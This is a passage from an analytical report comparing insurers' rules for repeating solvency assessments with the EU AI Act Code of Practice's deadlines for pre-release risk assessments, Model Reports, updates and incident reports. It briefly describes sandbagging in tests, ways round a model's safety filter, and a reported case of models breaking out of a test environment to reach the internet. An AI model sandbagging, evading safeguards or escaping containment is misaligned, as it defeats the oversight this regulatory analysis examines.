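BaFin published a first review of the resulting Non-regular ORSAs in August 2020. BaFin said that insurers had taken the new market conditions into account when they calculated their current solvency. However, some had not yet analysed how the pandemic would affect their future business and claims, so their ORSAs lacked one of the main elements. From such an assessment, the board can learn that the company has survived the fall in share prices, but not whether it could survive a second lockdown.

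In the same review, BaFin said that an insurer did not need a separate assessment if its latest findings had already gone into a regular ORSA. The duty therefore depended partly on the timing of the regular ORSA. An insurer whose board approved its regular ORSA in February 2020 might have needed a second one within weeks, while a competitor still working on its assessment could add the pandemic to it.

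The Actuarial Association of Europe's response described different approaches in other countries. The Belgian supervisor asked all insurers to perform a specific ORSA before the end of 2020, covering their solvency, liquidity and ability to keep operating. Belgium's central bank, the National Bank of Belgium, had issued a communication on COVID-19 scenario analyses in July. The French supervisor gave insurers more time to submit their ORSA reports so they could include the pandemic's effects. In November, the Central Bank of Ireland surveyed insurers about certain lines of business and asked what stress tests they had carried out.

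Belgium's approach removed the risk that an insurer would overlook the trigger or explain it away. But it also required an ORSA from companies that the pandemic had barely affected, and an insurer could still meet the deadline nine months after share prices fell. France spared insurers from doing the same work twice, but its supervisor had to wait longer for new reports while the old ones were of little use.

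EIOPA (2020) proposed a common approach on December 23, 2020. It said the situation "calls for" a Non-regular ORSA if the pandemic materially affects an insurer's risk profile, particularly if the insurer's regular ORSA could not take the effects into account.

In *No need for separate COVID-19 supervisory statement for the ORSA* (2021), the insurers' federation Insurance Europe agreed that companies should assess their solvency in light of the pandemic, but objected that Solvency II already contained most of the proposed requirements. It also argued that the pandemic was not a new risk in itself but affected risks that insurers already faced. An insurer whose ORSA tested a fall in share prices and a rise in deaths may already have covered much of a pandemic's effect, but not all of it unless it tested both at the same time. BaFin's checks showed that insurers rarely combined market and insurance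 risks.

The Actuarial Association of Europe had a similar objection. It did not expect the statement to change what insurers did, since the duty already existed and the pandemic would be a significant change for many of them. It also asked whether an insurer should judge if its regular ORSA had failed to anticipate the pandemic by checking for a pandemic scenario or by comparing its old projections with what had happened. The two tests can give different results. An ORSA with no pandemic scenario may still have projected the insurer's capital correctly if a fall in motor claims during lockdown offset its losses on shares.

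The actuaries also raised a practical problem with stress tests, which normally start from ordinary conditions. In March 2020, conditions were already extreme. Investors were demanding unusually high interest on company bonds, which had reduced the bonds' value. An insurer that applied its usual shock on top of that might get an unrealistic result, but leaving the shock out would mean assuming that the worst was over. This may help explain why some of the assessments BaFin reviewed did not look ahead.

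The final statement is weaker than the draft, which said that the situation should trigger a Non-regular ORSA where the effects are material. EIOPA instead tells insurers to assess continuously whether they need one, and mentions that they may discuss this with their supervisor. Its examples of material changes are changes in market or credit risk, changes in underwriting results in the lines most affected, and major changes to business models, products or plans. EIOPA also removed the description of the pandemic as a new risk and the sentence that prompted the actuaries' question, which the final statement does not answer.

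EIOPA also published the statement late, on July 19, 2021, 16 months after the fall in share prices. By then, insurers on an annual cycle should have performed at least one regular ORSA since the pandemic began. In the accompanying announcement, *Supervisory statement on the ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021), EIOPA said it expected most insurers to have already included the pandemic in their ORSA. The statement could therefore hardly speed up their first response, although it also applies, with adjustments, to similar situations in future.

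It is unclear how many Non-regular ORSAs the pandemic caused. In an August 2020 article, BaFin said it would monitor whether their number increased, but neither that article nor BaFin's review of the first reports contains a count. Nakamura (2021), in *ドイツの生命保険監督を巡る動向（１）*, a Japanese summary of BaFin's annual report for 2020, notes that German insurers' ability to meet their capital requirements changed little. One reason was the volatility adjustment, which softens the effect of market swings on an insurer's balance sheet. Stress tests in the ORSAs suggested that the industry could withstand another market shock like that of March 2020.

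A board could not have known in April 2020 how long the fall in share prices would last, and a finding that the company could survive another fall was useful in itself, even if some of the early assessments may look unnecessary in hindsight. The volatility adjustment is also a reason for caution about triggers based on the solvency ratio. If it keeps the ratio stable during a crisis, the ratio may not cross the threshold even though the insurer's risks have changed.

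### Higher interest rates and inflation in 2022

The next large shock exposed a different weakness in such triggers. Between July and December 2022, the European Central Bank raised its deposit rate from −0.5% to 2%, and euro area inflation rose above 10%. BaFin's and EIOPA's publications on the pandemic predate these increases, so they don't cover how many insurers repeated their ORSA in response. Some triggers could have failed because of how Solvency II measures capital.

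Higher interest rates reduce the value of an insurer's bonds. They also reduce the value of its promises to policyholders, because it needs less money today to pay a fixed sum in 20 years. Suppose a life insurer has bonds worth €1,000 million and promises worth €900 million, which leaves €100 million of capital. If rates rise by two percentage points, its bonds might lose 12% of their value, and its promises might lose 20% because they run for longer. The bonds would then be worth €880 million and the promises €720 million, so its capital would rise to €160 million. Unless its SCR also grew by 60% or more, its solvency ratio would improve, and a trigger based only on a fall in the ratio would not apply.

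The insurer may nevertheless be in greater danger than before. If its customers can cancel their policies and withdraw the €900 million they have saved, many may do so, because banks now offer better interest. If all of them left, the bonds would be worth €20 million less than the insurer owed them. An insurer with this problem needs a trigger based on cancellations, such as a monthly rate twice what the last ORSA assumed, or one based on large changes in interest rates in either direction.

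Inflation is a problem for property insurers mainly because it is gradual. Suppose the home insurer has set aside €200 million for claims, and building costs rise by one percentage point a month more than it assumed. Each month adds about €2 million to its expected payments, which is within ordinary fluctuation. After eight months the total is €16 million, and its solvency ratio has fallen from 150% to 134%. Neither ratio threshold in the table above would be met, although the insurer has lost more than a tenth of its capital and is still underpricing its policies. A trigger for building costs, set at 5% above those assumed in the last ORSA, would have been met after five months.

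## What an AI developer must report before releasing a model

Before a takeover or another major decision, an insurer must consider how it would affect its risks and capital. The Code requires a similar check before a developer releases a model, but sets out the steps in much more detail. The developer runs light tests while it builds the model, confirms its Framework, carries out a full risk assessment, decides whether to proceed and writes a Model Report. It must also keep records of these steps, and the AI Office can request those records.

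### Notifying the Commission and confirming the Framework

The Commission should learn of a model well before its release. Article 52(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model gains high-impact capabilities or the developer learns that it will. Developers can often foresee this because the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities based on the amount of computation used to train it. *Recital 112*, the Act's explanation of the rule as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that developers allocate computing resources before training starts. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), reports that the Commission's guidelines explicitly say notification may be necessary before training is complete.

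A developer may argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its developer failed to notify the Commission about it.

Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a developer must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notification or at least two weeks before release, whichever is earlier. These deadlines matter most for a developer's first model with systemic risk. A developer that already has a Framework can presumably rely on it for later models unless those models require changes to it.

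### Light tests during development

Under Measure 1.2, a developer assesses a model's risks continuously, from development until after release. Much of this work uses "lighter-touch" tests, such as an automated set of hacking exercises. These tests do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The developer explains in the Framework why it tests when it does. It might test the model every month, after each fixed amount of training computation, or before giving the model access to new tools.

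These tests show whether the developer needs to examine the model more closely. For example, if a partly trained model solves twice as many hacking exercises as it did a month earlier, the developer may have to test it in more depth or begin a full assessment early. The Code sets no deadline for sending the results to the AI Office, so the Office may not learn of the increase until it receives the Model Report.

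The Code largely lets the developer choose its test points, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is vague about them. OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed materially. Neither example depends on the amount of training, so neither would necessarily lead OpenAI to test a new model during training. But the document is a public summary of the Framework under the Code, and the version for the AI Office may be more specific.

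### The full risk assessment

Before release, the developer must complete a full assessment, which starts with identifying the model's systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues require every developer to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure, and describe scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm.

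The developer then analyses each risk by combining tests of the model with other information, such as past incidents and expert interviews. It uses this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate may be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

The tests must show what the model is capable of. A model may refuse to write malicious software at first, but comply after a tester rewords the request or retrains the model slightly. The Code therefore requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. Testers also need suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must reduce the risk of "sandbagging", when a model performs worse than it could because it is being tested. Separate tests check how well the safeguards withstand attack.

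Independent external evaluators must normally test the model as well. A developer may go without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it judges whether the risks are acceptable.

### Why 20 business days

Test teams need enough time to do this work. Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and testing methods. The period covers designing or adapting the tests, fixing errors in them, running them and analysing the results. External evaluators must have adequate time too. Teams can work in parallel, so a developer that assesses four risks does not need 80 business days.

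The figure is guidance, not a legal minimum. A developer could defend a shorter period for an automated test it has already used on ten similar models, but might need much longer for a study in which volunteers attempt a laboratory task with and without the model's help. The AI Office could still argue that five days was inadequate for an unfamiliar risk.

A long test period is less useful if the model changes during it. If testers receive a version of the model on February 1 and the developer improves its coding ability on February 20, the earlier biology results may still hold, but the cyber results probably will not. The Code allows the developer to reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so the developer has to decide which tests to repeat.

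### The decision to proceed

The developer compares the results with the criteria in its Framework, allowing for a safety margin. The margin must account for possible test errors, later improvements in the model and safeguards that may fail. For example, a Framework might require stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 50% of a set of difficult cyberattacks. If a model completes 46%, a developer with a margin of five percentage points would treat it as having reached the threshold. OpenAI's Framework describes a similar practice, in which the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

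The developer chooses the criteria itself but must do so in advance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this critical because it prevents a company from simply accepting more risk when a release is near. The protection is incomplete because a developer may still update its Framework. It must then explain the change in a changelog that the AI Office receives with the new version, so the regulator would at least see a late change.

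Every developer must consider four risks and set measurable tiers for each: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's published Framework has three tiers for each of the first three risks but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Unless the confidential version contains tiers for manipulation, OpenAI would have no measurable threshold to apply to this risk before a release.

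If a developer adds safeguards or restricts access because the risks are unacceptable, or because it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must then repeat the assessment. A bad result in the last week of testing is therefore likely to delay the release.

### What goes into the Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out the contents of the Model Report. The last column of the table shows which parts a developer must include in the interim report if it sends the full one late.

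| Measure | Contents | In the interim report? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model's design, capabilities, training and expected use; its different versions; the principles and instructions it is meant to follow | No |
| 7.2 | Why the risks are acceptable, when this reasoning would no longer hold, and how the company decided to proceed | Yes |
| 7.3 | Results of the risk assessment and tests; safeguards and their limitations; protection against theft; plans for developing the model over the next six months | No |
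| 7.4 | Available reports by external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons why no external evaluator took part | No |
| 7.5 | Information on changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique that makes models much more capable | Yes |

The developer must provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, along with the test results. The AI Office can ask for more. The Office can use the samples to check some of the developer's conclusions. For example, it might find that a model's reassuringly low score of 20% on a hacking test was partly due to a software fault in the test that often made the model fail.

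The developer must also describe the conditions under which its reasoning would fail. For example, if it argues that a model's biological knowledge is acceptable because a filter blocks dangerous requests, a reliable way around the filter would be one such condition. Writing these conditions down before release makes a problem harder to dismiss later.

Small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail to the extent that their size and capacity require it.

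### Finished before release, delivered by release

A developer must finish the full assessment and create the Model Report before it releases the model. It must give the AI Office access to the report no later than the moment of release. Summaries of the Code often treat the two deadlines as one. For example, the Future of Life Institute and *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, both say that developers must submit the report before release.

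As a result, the AI Office has no guaranteed time to read the report before people start using the model, and the developer does not need its approval. If the AI Office finds a serious mistake, it has to act after the release. How quickly it can act depends partly on its staff. In a statement published with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting in 2025 recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people, although they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have duties for systemic risk.

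To make a release easier, Measure 7.7 allows a developer to provide the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report "without delay". The Code does not define good faith or describe a procedure for requesting the extra time. A developer that delayed the report for every release would presumably find it harder to persuade the AI Office of its good faith.

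The extension gives a developer more time to deliver the full report, not to finish the assessment, because the interim report must already justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. Until the full report arrives, the AI Office can read the developer's reasoning but may lack the full test results, samples and external evaluators' reports it needs to check that reasoning. This could last three weeks, during which many people may already be using the model.

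### A calendar for a release on March 1, 2027

Suppose a developer plans to release its first model with systemic risk on Monday, March 1, 2027. It allows 20 business days for a public call for external evaluators, then another 20 for the tests. The table ignores public holidays.

| Date | Step | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Public call for evaluators opens | It can stay open for 20 business days, until January 29 |
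| February 1 | Tests begin | Latest start for 20 business days of testing before release |
| February 15 | Developer confirms the Framework | Two weeks before release |
| February 22 | AI Office has access to the Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| February 26 | Tests end | The twentieth business day |
| March 1 | Release | Full Model Report due, unless the developer delays it and sends an interim report |
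| March 22 | Delayed full Model Report due | 15 business days after release |

These are the latest possible dates, and a sensible developer would start earlier. If the tests end on Friday, February 26, the developer has only a weekend to judge the results and finish the Model Report, with no time to add a safeguard and retest the model. On this schedule, the developer would also have to choose its external evaluators and give them access over a single weekend.

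The four-week limit after notification may make the Framework due much earlier. If the developer learns on October 5, 2026 that its planned training will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it must notify the Commission by October 19. If it notifies on that day, it must confirm its Framework by November 16, more than three months before release. February 15 determines the deadline only if the developer notifies the Commission after January 18, 2027.

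The early deadline gives the AI Office time to study the developer's general method. But the Framework need not include the model's test results, so the Office may know little about the model itself until March 1.

### Models no riskier than an earlier one

Many new models are smaller, cheaper versions of existing ones. The Code reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a "safe reference model". The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a small model may qualify for biological risk but not for cyber offence.

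A model can serve as the reference if the developer has fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent its Model Report to the AI Office. Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify without a Model Report. In either case, the developer must know the reference model's characteristics well enough and have no reason to doubt its safety. Developers will mostly use their own models, because they rarely have all the information they need about a competitor's.

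The new model then has to pass three checks. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks (standard tests of ability), apart from negligible differences or small increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the models must have no known differences, such as weaker safeguards in the new one, that are likely to raise the risk materially. A small model with lower scores could fail the third check if its developer removed a filter to make it faster.

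A developer doesn't need independent external evaluators for a risk on which the new model qualifies, and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release to study that risk. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the developer is exempt from updating its Model Report every six months and may not have to publish a summary of it. The developer must still assess the model and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

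The approach works only while the reference model remains safe. If that model no longer qualifies as safe, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped. Suppose the developer releases a small model in May 2027 and compares it with its March model. On September 10, researchers discover a way to get detailed help with biological weapons from the March model. The developer then has until March 10, 2028 to find another reference or complete the skipped work on the small model.

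Developers release new models every few months, so the small model may have left the market before the six months end. But if the discovery also undermines the developer's reasons for considering the small model acceptable, the developer cannot simply wait and must update that model's report within a reasonable time. The Code allows the developer to test the small model against the new method before the six months end.

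### Public system cards and confidential Model Reports

Most of what outsiders know about pre-release tests comes from system cards or model cards, which developers publish to describe their models' abilities and safety tests. These are separate from the Model Reports under the Code. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers submit Frameworks and Model Reports through EU SEND, a platform that keeps the information confidential. A developer can instead give the AI Office a public link to its Model Report.

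OpenAI's Framework makes the same distinction. The company records the results of its risk assessment in a Model Report and also publishes details in system cards or other documents. It can leave sensitive information, such as an example of how to get around a safeguard, out of a system card, but generally not out of the Model Report.

CSET criticised the Code's narrow conditions for publishing summaries of Model Reports because they make outside scrutiny much harder. Outsiders cannot normally see when the AI Office received a Model Report or whether the developer used the 15-day extension. They can compare a model's release date with the date its system card was published, but a late system card does not prove that the Model Report was late.

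A complaint against OpenAI shows how confusing the different documents can be. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke a Californian law requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI's Framework provides for risk tiers, but the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra assign none. OpenAI instead assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law.

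OpenAI's Model Reports may contain the missing tiers, so the company has not necessarily breached the Code. But without seeing those reports, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assessed loss of control as its Framework requires. This matters because in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and gained access to the internet.

### How soon developers published safety reports

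Developers published some reports immediately after release and others weeks later. The table compares dates for five major models. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and the information on GPT-6 Astra comes from Forlini. The other dates come from the developers' own announcements and reports.

| Model | Release | First published safety report | Gap |
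|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | April 2025 | Almost a month |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 22, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | Six weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September 2026 | By September 14, 2026 | Less than two weeks, possibly none |

The first four releases came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the Code's deadlines did not apply to them. They show that reporting on release day was already feasible. If Google and xAI had sent Model Reports to the AI Office as late as they published these reports, they would have exceeded even the 15 business days the Code now allows.

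The evidence since then is thinner. OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it tests models extensively before release and publishes system cards with major releases. That would mean no gap between Astra's release and its system card, although Forlini's article does not give the card's date.

PauseAI also complained that Google's first report did not mention external testing, and that when Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on April 28, 2025, it did not identify them. PauseAI accused Google of breaking the spirit of an international safety commitment by publishing late, and of breaking another commitment by not disclosing whether governments had taken part in the tests. This is the complainant's account, but the missing information is important because a reader cannot judge an external test without knowing who carried it out.

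A staged release can make it unclear when a report is due. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and the model itself in July. If the preview was commercially available in the EU, it would probably count as the release under the AI Act, and the Model Report would have been due in June rather than July.

### Complaints about rushed or missing tests

A developer can report on time even if it tested the model too briefly. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days for some safety tests, compared with several months for earlier models. That month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. Both accounts predate the Code, which gives 20 business days as an example of testing time, longer than the recent tests the newspaper described but shorter than the earlier ones. A few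 days of testing would now be hard to justify for a new or complex risk, though perhaps not for a routine automated test.

In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would not receive new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Access did not end permanently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the institute in December 2026, describes tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

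The British institute depends largely on the companies' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models and safety evidence before release as a gap in British regulation. A developer that refuses the institute access does not necessarily breach the Code, because it can choose other qualified evaluators and explain that choice in its Model Report, as the Code requires. If it uses none, it must show that it was entitled to do so.

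Employees are more likely than outsiders to know whether a company finished its tests in time. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing. An employee who knows that a developer released a model before finishing the assessment can therefore tell the AI Office, even if the Model Report arrived on the day of release.

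## Updating a Model Report after release

The AI Office receives a Model Report by the day of release, but people keep finding new uses for a model afterwards, and the developer often keeps improving it. Measure 7.6 of the Code therefore requires the developer to update the report when the report's reasoning no longer holds and, for the developer's most capable models, at least every six months. Much shorter deadlines apply after a serious incident.

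### When the reasoning no longer holds

A developer must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The developer does not need proof, so a credible warning from a researcher may be enough. But if the answer key turns out to be wrong for three of 2,000 test questions and correcting it barely changes the model's score, the justification has not been materially undermined.

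The test concerns the developer's argument, which can fail even if the model stays the same. For example, the developer from the previous section releases its model on March 1, 2027. It considers the model acceptable because the model failed most hacking tests and a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. In April an engineer discovers that a software fault ended many of the hacking tests early. The model is no more dangerous than it was in March, but its low score is no longer good evidence that it is safe.

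The Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives five examples of grounds for an update. The table applies them to the March model.

| Ground for an update | Example |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer named in the Model Report has come about | Someone publishes a reliable way around the biology filter |
| The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (what its setup allows it to do) have changed or will change materially | The developer trains the model further or connects it to a web browser |
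| The model's use, or the way companies build it into products, has changed or will change materially | An energy company starts using the model to run parts of its grid |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | A competitor's comparable model almost shuts down a hospital's computers |
| New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate | A better testing method shows that the old tests underestimated such models |

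A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. A near miss with one company's model can oblige competitors with similar models to review their own reports. However, a developer judges which models are similar from the information it has, and competitors may not publish enough for it to tell.

Updating a Model Report takes much more work than correcting its text. The developer must repeat the full risk assessment, except for any parts it can reuse, then revise the report and add a changelog. This work gives the developer a reason to regard a new problem as immaterial, just as an insurer may hesitate to start an early ORSA.

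### Conditions the developer writes in advance

The Model Report lists the conditions under which its justification would fail (Measure 7.2). These conditions work much like the triggers in an insurer's ORSA policy. The AI Office receives the list with the report, so if its staff read about a new way around the biology filter, they can ask why the developer hasn't sent an update.

The list's usefulness depends on how precise the conditions are. The Code requires a developer to define its risk tiers in measurable terms, but not these conditions. One developer might write that its justification fails if "safeguards become significantly less effective", and another that it fails if testers get past the biology filter in more than 5% of attempts. If an outside tester then succeeds in eight attempts out of 100, the second developer has to update its report, while the first can still argue that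 the drop in effectiveness isn't significant.

The developer only has to list conditions it can reasonably foresee. The other four grounds are meant to cover surprises, but they leave the developer more room to decide whether a surprise is material.

### How the developer is meant to notice

Measure 3.5 requires "post-market monitoring" from the day of release until the developer stops offering the model, partly to show whether the Model Report needs an update. The Code lists 11 example methods, which a developer must take into account but does not have to adopt in full.

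Developers can use different methods to detect different reasons for updating a report. Privacy-preserving records of requests could show that customers have begun to use a chatbot model mainly as an unattended agent. Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting faults, can reveal ways around a safeguard. A search of known malware and public forums may show that criminals are using the model. A developer that runs its own products, such as a chatbot, must also monitor the model in those products.

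Monitoring is much harder for a model that anyone can download. Its users run it on their own computers, so the developer has no record of their requests and depends on public sources and volunteers. Copies also remain in use after the developer withdraws the model and the monitoring period ends.

The developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release. Evaluators receive the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The developer may not train its models on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can delay publication of their findings by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. Because of this delay, competitors with similar models may have to wait six weeks to learn of a problem that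 the developer learns of at once.

The AI Office has begun to discuss monitoring with the companies that signed the Code. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a meeting on July 17, 2026, at which the Office explained how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests.

### Three separate time limits

The strictest time limit applies when a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update. The developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed model on the market. Without this rule, a company could release a modest model with a thorough report, then make the model far more capable a week later. The rule can also cover changes that involve no training, such as giving the model access to more tools or more computing power for each answer.

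The limit does not apply to a change that only the company's own staff use. A developer could also try to avoid the limit by upgrading the model in small steps. If five upgrades each raise the model's score on a hacking test by two percentage points, the developer might call every one immaterial. But the test under Measure 7.6 is whether the justification in the report still holds. That justification is based on the score at release, so the developer should count all ten points.

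For all other updates, the developer "should" finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for the update. The Code specifies no number of days, but its example of 20 business days for testing suggests that a month or two would often be defensible. A developer may need much less time if it only has to repeat one automated test.

The developer must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming it. The developer can delay delivery by up to 15 business days under the same conditions as for a first Model Report. That delay is meant to make a release easier, so it would be hard to justify for an update that follows an outsider's discovery.

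The table shows how the last two limits could work together after such a discovery.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 12 | A researcher shows the developer a way around the biology filter |
| April 16 | The developer blocks this particular method |
| April 19 to May 14 | Testers spend 20 business days looking for similar methods |
| May 28 | Management approves the updated Model Report |
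| June 4 | Last day to give the AI Office access to it |

The AI Office could learn of the problem 53 days after the developer did. If management took three more weeks to approve the update, the last day would move to June 25. The developer must still protect the model in the meantime, because its duty to reduce unacceptable risks does not depend on the report. It may have to restrict or withdraw the model in April, but the AI Office may be unable to judge until June whether blocking one method was enough.

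### Six months at most, with three exceptions

A developer must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable models on the market. For the March model, the first update would be due on September 1, 2027. The update requires a full assessment, so any new tests that need 20 business days would have to start by August 4. The six-month period presumably restarts with each update, so a report sent on June 4 would move the next deadline to December 4.

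The Code does not specify how many models count as a developer's "most capable". A company might offer a general model alongside a specialised one that is better at programming but worse at everything else. The safer reading is that both qualify.

A developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. A change must be material to trigger an early update, but even a minor change seems to rule out this exception, so a developer that has made several minor upgrades must still report after six months.

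The word "affordances" could narrow the exception further. The Code lists affordances "and other systemic risk sources" together, without identifying which items are which. The list includes access to tools and computing power, the number of users, and the balance between attackers and defenders. If the number of users counts as an affordance, almost no successful model stays unchanged for six months, but a developer would probably argue that it does not count.

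The developer can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, so that it does not have to write two large reports at nearly the same time. But suppose it skips the September update because it plans to release a new model on September 20, and then postpones the release to November 15. The Code does not cover delays. The AI Office could reasonably demand the missing update as soon as the plan changes, but the developer could reply that it met the condition on September 1.

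A developer need not reassess an older model in the Model Report for a new one. The older model may stay on sale for years, but the six-month update duty stops applying once it is no longer among the company's most capable models. After that, only a trigger can require an update. A company that replaces its best model every four or five months might therefore never have to send a scheduled update. The six-month limit matters most for developers that release new models slowly or keep upgrading the same one.

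The remaining exception covers models that are similarly safe or safer than an earlier model on every systemic risk the developer has identified.

### A capability that outsiders discover later

Suppose that in July 2027 a university team finds that the March model can plan a cyberattack on a power grid if the user breaks the task into small steps. The developer has not altered the model since March. It is unclear whether the model's capabilities have changed, and therefore whether the developer still owes a report on September 1.

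On a literal reading, the model's capabilities have not changed, since it could do this all along and nobody had prompted it in the right way. The developer could therefore skip the September update. The discovery may still trigger an earlier update, because it suggests that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. But that update is due within a reasonable time rather than by a fixed date, and only if the developer accepts that the finding is material. If the developer wrongly decides that it is not, the September update that should have corrected the mistake is no longer required.

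There are good arguments for a broader reading. The Code asks signatories to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. It also defines "model elicitation", or drawing out what a model can do, as work that enhances the model's capabilities. By that definition, the university team has changed what the model can do, not just measured it.

The answer is easier if a start-up builds software that lets the March model work on a task for three days without supervision. The software gives the model access to a new tool, which changes its affordances, and the exception covers changes made by outsiders as well as by the developer. The developer would owe the September report, provided its monitoring had detected the start-up's product.

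### How the test compares with the insurers' rule

The table compares the insurers' rule for a Non-regular ORSA with the one for Model Reports.

| | Non-regular ORSA | Model Report update |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant change in the risk profile | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk is materially undermined |
| Time to complete | "Without any delay" | Before release of a deliberate change; otherwise "a reasonable amount of time" |
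| Time to send | Two weeks after the assessment ends | Five business days after approval |
| Maximum interval if nothing triggers it | Normally one year | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; none for other models |

The Code's trigger is better suited than the rule for insurers to a field where tests are unreliable, because finding a faulty test is plainly a ground for updating a Model Report. The rule for insurers concerns their risks, and only EIOPA's explanatory text makes clear that correcting an internal model may also call for a new ORSA.

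The insurers' rule is stricter about speed. An insurer has to explain every week of delay, whereas the Code allows a developer a reasonable time. Neither rule sets a deadline for finishing the work.

### Deadlines after a serious incident

The Code is far more precise about serious incidents. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Measure 9.3 of the Code sets the deadline in days, depending on the harm.

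| Harm to which the model directly or indirectly led | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | Within 5 days |
| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

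The time limit for each report starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer can report late only in exceptional circumstances.

The initial report states when the incident happened, who suffered what harm, which model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. The developer can leave out its root cause analysis at this stage, and it notes which other facts it does not yet have. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. A final report with all the required information is due within 60 days of resolution.

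For example, if a developer learns on May 3, 2027 that criminals used its model in March to break into a hospital's computers, its initial report is due by May 8. If it sends that report on May 8, an intermediate report is due by June 5. If it resolves the incident on June 20, it has 60 days, until August 19, to send the final report. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer therefore has considerable influence over when the 60 days begin.

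The same break-in may also require a Model Report update, since a serious incident is one of the five grounds for an update. The AI Office would hear about the incident within days but might wait weeks for the developer's revised assessment of the model's risks. A near miss can also be a ground for an update, but it does not require an incident report.

On November 4, 2025, the European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

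### Two incidents that took months to report

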